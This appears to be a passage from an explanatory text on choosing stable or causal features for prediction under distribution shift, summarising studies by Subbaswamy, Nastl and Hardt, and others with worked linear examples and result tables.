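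In the linear models described earlier, a stable predictor's error is constant, so its regret depends only on the best predictor's error. If all the unstable effects are zero, a predictor that removes only the unstable influences is as good as the best one. With a single unstable effect that the best predictor can use, that predictor's error approaches zero as the effect grows. A stable predictor's regret is therefore largest when the association it discards is strongest. In the earlier linear example with an unstable coefficient a, the lowest possible error is 1/(5 + a²). This is 0.2 at a = 0, the same as the stable predictor's error, and about 0.01 at a = 10.

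A model trained on all the features comes close to this limit only near its training environment. Whether to use it therefore depends on which environments are likely, and Subbaswamy and colleagues propose a procedure for a modeller who can express this as a probability distribution:

1. Start with the features of a stable predictor.
2. Draw many possible environments from the distribution.
3. For each remaining feature, calculate the average error over these environments if the model also used that feature.
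4. Add the feature that lowers the average most, and repeat until no feature lowers it.

The procedure was tested in a simulation with one unstable coefficient. The coefficient followed a normal distribution centred on its training value, with a standard deviation that ranged from 1 to 4. The model with all the features had a lower average error than the stable model up to a standard deviation of about 3.1, but its largest error was higher at every standard deviation. The procedure's choice is based only on average error, so up to a standard deviation of about 3.3 the model it chose had the same high largest error as the model with all the features.

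Giving an unstable feature less weight can be better than keeping it at full weight or dropping it. In the linear example, suppose a has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The average error is 0.28 for the predictor trained at a = 5 and 0.20 for the stable predictor. The weights that minimise the average error over this distribution reduce it to 0.13. However, those weights give an error of 0.72 at a = −5, where the stable predictor's error is still 0.20.

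Subbaswamy and colleagues also measured the trade-off on the bicycle rental data, which had earlier been used to test graph surgery. This time they trained random forests on one season and tested them on the other three. One model used all four weather variables, and the stable model used only humidity and wind speed.

| Mean squared error | All four features | Humidity and wind speed |
|---|---|---|
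| Training season, median | 37 | 41 |
| Other seasons, average | 51 | 58 |
| Other seasons, range from lowest to highest | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was worse on average, even in new seasons, but its errors varied much less. The researchers used data from all four seasons to choose its features, so a modeller with data from only one season could not have built it. They suspect that the mechanism behind the rentals changes with the season, in which case no feature set would be fully stable.

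### Causal features against all features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causes of the target are more reliable in new settings. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came divided into domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task, and they trained the models on some domains and tested them on others.

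They sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The *arguably causal* set added features that plausibly affect the target, even if the target may also affect them. The table shows how much the sets differed in size.

| Task | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
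|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Income | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Unemployment | 11 | 21 | 26 |
| Hospital mortality | 5 | 1,445 | 7,491 |

The main comparison involved about 42,000 models, including boosted trees and several kinds of neural network. In all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features did at least as well as those that used the causal ones in every task.

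Using only causal features did not reduce the loss of accuracy in new domains either. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy than models with the causal ones. In 15 tasks, there was no clear difference in loss between models with all the features and models with the arguably causal ones.

Eight tasks had enough training domains to run methods such as invariant risk minimisation, and these methods never beat ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that search for causes rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in one of six tasks, and FCI in one of 14. Another algorithm returned weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

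These results are strong evidence against the rule of using only causes. They are weaker evidence against the methods based on mutable variables, because nobody specified which mechanisms might change or looked for features that would be stable under those changes. The tests also measured accuracy in particular new domains, whereas the theoretical guarantee is for the worst one.

### Did the researchers mislabel the causes?

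Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether mistakes in how they labelled the features could explain the results. They removed the causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random feature sets for each task. In 15 of the 16 tasks, none of the reduced or random sets clearly beat the full set. A single mislabelled feature therefore cannot explain the general pattern.

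The exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. Every feature set that beat the full one left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the answer. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this. One possibility is that schools teach skills at different times, so a skill that is easy for students at one school is hard at another.

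How strictly features are labelled as causal matters more than occasional labelling mistakes. In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet did not qualify because people also change their weight and eating habits after a diagnosis. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome, so they are a poor test of whether causal relationships are stable.

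The comparison with the arguably causal features is fairer and shows smaller differences. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) responded directly to these findings in *When Shift Happens*. Slides for a later presentation, *When Shifts Happen*, include accuracies for the same three kinds of feature set. With boosted trees, accuracy in new domains was 69.9% for the causal features, 76.7% for the arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all of them. With a simple neural network, it was 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%, so leaving out the implausible causes was slightly better than using all the features.

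### Were the shifts too mild?

Causal features have the lowest worst-case error only if the other features can change a lot. In synthetic experiments, Nastl and Hardt confirmed that causal features became the most accurate only after a strong shift. Some of the real shifts had small effects. In the unemployment task, for example, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points in the new domain.

Salaudeen and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of causal methods. A suitable benchmark needs spurious associations that reverse, or become much less informative, in the new domain. When they reverse, higher accuracy in the old domain no longer reliably means higher accuracy in the new one. Most of Nastl and Hardt's results do not show this pattern, because the features that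 gave the best accuracy in old domains also gave the best accuracy in new ones.

Mild shifts are only part of the explanation. In five tasks, Nastl and Hardt also identified features that are effects of the target. Models that used only these features did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the tasks, but adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. So a feature that is unreliable alone can still be useful in combination with others.

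Nastl and Hardt suggest another explanation. They argue that if each domain is a reweighted version of the others, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in the rest. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features determine the label, but it is not true in general. In the earlier binary example, every combination of features and label occurs in every environment, so each environment is a reweighted version of the others. Yet the best classifier changes when X₂ stops matching the label.

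They name two tasks where causal methods may still help: predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of records system. In both, the change is specific and someone could have anticipated it.

### Missing causes and useful proxies

The rule of using only causes assumes that the data include all of them. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* analyses what happens when one is missing. In its example, the target Y has a recorded cause C₂ and an unrecorded cause C₁:

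Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise,

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

All the causes and noise terms are independent and have variance 1. X does not affect Y, but it carries information about the missing cause C₁, which makes it a *proxy* for C₁. For example, a laboratory measurement can be a proxy for a physiological state that nobody observes directly.

Suppose a modeller trains on one environment where C₁ has mean 0. The best prediction is C₂ when using C₂ alone, and 1.5C₂ + 0.5X when using both features. The table shows the mean squared errors of these two predictions in that environment and two others.

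| Environment | C₂ only | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Variance of the noise in X rises from 1 to 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

When the missing cause, C₁, shifts, the model that uses only a true cause predicts worst because its input carries no information about the shift. Including the proxy X corrects part of the error, since X rises along with C₁. X makes predictions worse only when its link to C₁ weakens, which here requires a noise variance above 3.

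Reddy and colleagues explain the results on real data similarly. They argue that the domains differ in the distribution of hidden confounders and that the additional features act as proxies for them. They show that adding such features increases the information about the target within each environment and makes the target's distribution given the features vary less between environments. A feature with no causal link to the target can therefore make a predictor more stable. They also conclude that generalising well under these shifts requires learning relationships specific to each environment, which is impossible with a single dataset from one environment.

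This explanation fits the evidence better than the others because it accounts for the success of non-causal features even under substantial shifts. But it is hard to confirm because the supposed confounders are not in the data.

### What it costs to leave out the target's effects

Restricting a model to the target's causes also excludes the target's effects from its features. If nothing changes between training and deployment, the ideal feature set is the target's *Markov boundary*, which contains its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. If the data include all the relevant variables, no other feature adds information about the target once these are known.

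Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested how much knowing the Markov boundary improves predictions. They simulated 3,450 tasks with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 cases each, with no shift between training and test data. Restricting the model to the true boundary reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, 24% for a neural network and 12% for TabPFN, a model pre-trained on synthetic tables. The reductions were 4% for boosted trees and 2% for LASSO, which already select features. The benefit was small with fewer than 200 features.

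The benefit comes from having fewer coefficients to estimate. In a linear model with normally distributed features, p features, n cases and noise variance σ², estimation adds

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

to the expected squared error. With 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, 200 features add 0.25 and 20 features add 0.02. More data reduces the cost of unnecessary features, but it can't replace the information in a missing boundary feature. For every model that Wan and colleagues reported, leaving out one boundary feature cost more than including one unnecessary feature.

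Algorithms that try to learn the boundary from data made both kinds of mistake. With 200 features, one of them found only about half of the true boundary, and TabPFN predicted better with the features it selected than with all the features in 1.1% of tasks. Features selected by a more successful algorithm improved ridge regression in 98.9% of tasks at this size, but improved TabPFN in only 37.4%.

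Causal knowledge can help even without a shift, but mainly when there are many features, few cases and a reliable graph. But the Markov boundary is not a stable feature set, because it includes effects of the target whose mechanisms may change. A modeller who expects a shift should leave out the effects that the shift would make unreliable, but leaving out all effects as a precaution can greatly reduce accuracy.

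### Adapting the choice to the new environment

The modeller does not have to decide in advance if data from the new environment arrive in time. The method proposed in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* learns when to trust a proxy. It needs several training environments and a batch of cases from the new one, but no labels for those cases:

1. Fit a separate model for each candidate feature set, using the pooled training data.
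2. Summarise the features in each training environment, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that chooses a feature set, or a weighted average of the models, from this summary.
4. Apply the rule to the summary for the new environment.

In simulations of the example with C₁ and C₂, the method's average error was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it. When no training environment contained a shift, the method could not learn when to drop X and did no better than always using it. With noisy labels and only five cases per environment, it did worse than always using X.

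Some shifts are impossible to tell apart using the features alone. Extra variation in C₁ and extra noise in X can produce exactly the same distribution of the features. In the first case, X becomes more informative and the model should keep it. In the second, dropping X may be better. Deciding whether to keep X therefore requires some labelled cases or outside knowledge about which change is likely.

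On real data the gains were modest. With each day of the bicycle data treated as an environment, the stable method had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares on all four features. Invariant causal prediction found no stable features and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible method that adjusted every coefficient to the day had the lowest error, 30.4.

On income data from US states and Puerto Rico, the adaptive method had an error of 0.614 and least squares had an error of 0.617. With a learned summary, the flexible method did slightly better than both. With a simpler, fixed summary, its error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.8 for least squares. Adapting a model can introduce this kind of failure, because the method extrapolated badly when Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states.

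### When a few labelled cases are available

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a modeller has plenty of training data and a few labelled cases from the new environment. The modeller uses causal knowledge to list the feature sets that might be stable, and the list gets shorter as that knowledge increases.

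Their example concerns a skin cancer score Y with two recorded causes, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise,

X₃ = Y + noise,

X₄ = Y + noise.

Each noise term has variance 1. The new population has a different skin tone, which shifts X₃ by an amount t. The causes may shift too, but X₄ still depends on Y in the same way. The mean squared errors in the new population are:

| Features | Error |
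|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The stable set that includes a symptom is always better than the causes alone. Using all four features is better still if t is below about 1.2.

A model that uses only some of the causes can predict worse than one that ignores causal knowledge and uses all the features. If the training environments differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction correctly returns X₁ as a cause. But if X₂ also shifts by t in the new population, a model based on X₁ alone has an error of 2 + t², which is higher than the error from using all the features, whatever the size of the shift.

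Labelled cases from the new population can show which model to use. The number needed depends on the *margin*, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others. For two candidates, Kostin and colleagues prove that roughly 1/margin labelled cases are necessary and sufficient, apart from a minimum that depends on the number of features. The sufficiency result also assumes plenty of training data and a best candidate whose error is close to the lowest possible. Simply choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases may require about 1/margin² cases.

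The algorithm first rejects any candidate that is clearly worse than a model trained only on the new cases. It then repeatedly combines the remaining candidates and rejects those whose predictions are far from the combination's. The first step limits the damage if every item on the causal list is wrong.

Large shifts are easier to detect because they produce large margins. In the skin cancer simulation, four or eight labelled cases were enough for the algorithm to choose well after a large shift, even when it started with every possible feature set and no causal knowledge. Causal knowledge made little difference after a small shift because using all the features was best. It helped most after a medium shift with only four labelled cases, when a short list of candidates led to clearly lower errors than a long one.

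These results apply to linear models and one particular new environment. Causal knowledge is still just as valuable before the first labelled cases arrive, and in medicine those cases may be deaths that a better model would have helped to prevent.

### What decides the choice

The skin cancer example shows how the choice depends on the size of the shift, the harm done in the worst case and confidence in the graph. The table gives the errors when a symptom shifts by 3, including cases where the modeller wrongly assumed that X₄ would not change.

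| Features | No shift | X₃ shifts | X₄ shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose the modeller is sure that only X₃ can shift. Leaving X₃ out raises the error by 0.17 if there is no shift and lowers it by 0.83 if there is one, so leaving it out lowers the average error if the chance of the shift is more than one in six. If the shift is 1 instead of 3, using all four features is better even if the shift is certain.

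Average error is the right measure when mistakes in different environments can offset each other, as they might for a bicycle company planning a year's stock. A hospital deciding which pneumonia patients to send home has more reason to consider the worst case, because accurate predictions in other environments don't help patients whose risk the model underestimates. The hospital might reasonably leave out X₃ even if the chance of a shift were well below one in six.

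Confidence in the graph matters because, as in the X-ray example, a model that drops one feature relies more on those it keeps. If X₄ shifts instead of X₃, the supposedly stable model has twice the error of the model with all four features. A modeller who doubts that X₄ is stable can use only the causes, but this triples the error when nothing changes and is safe only if no important cause is missing.
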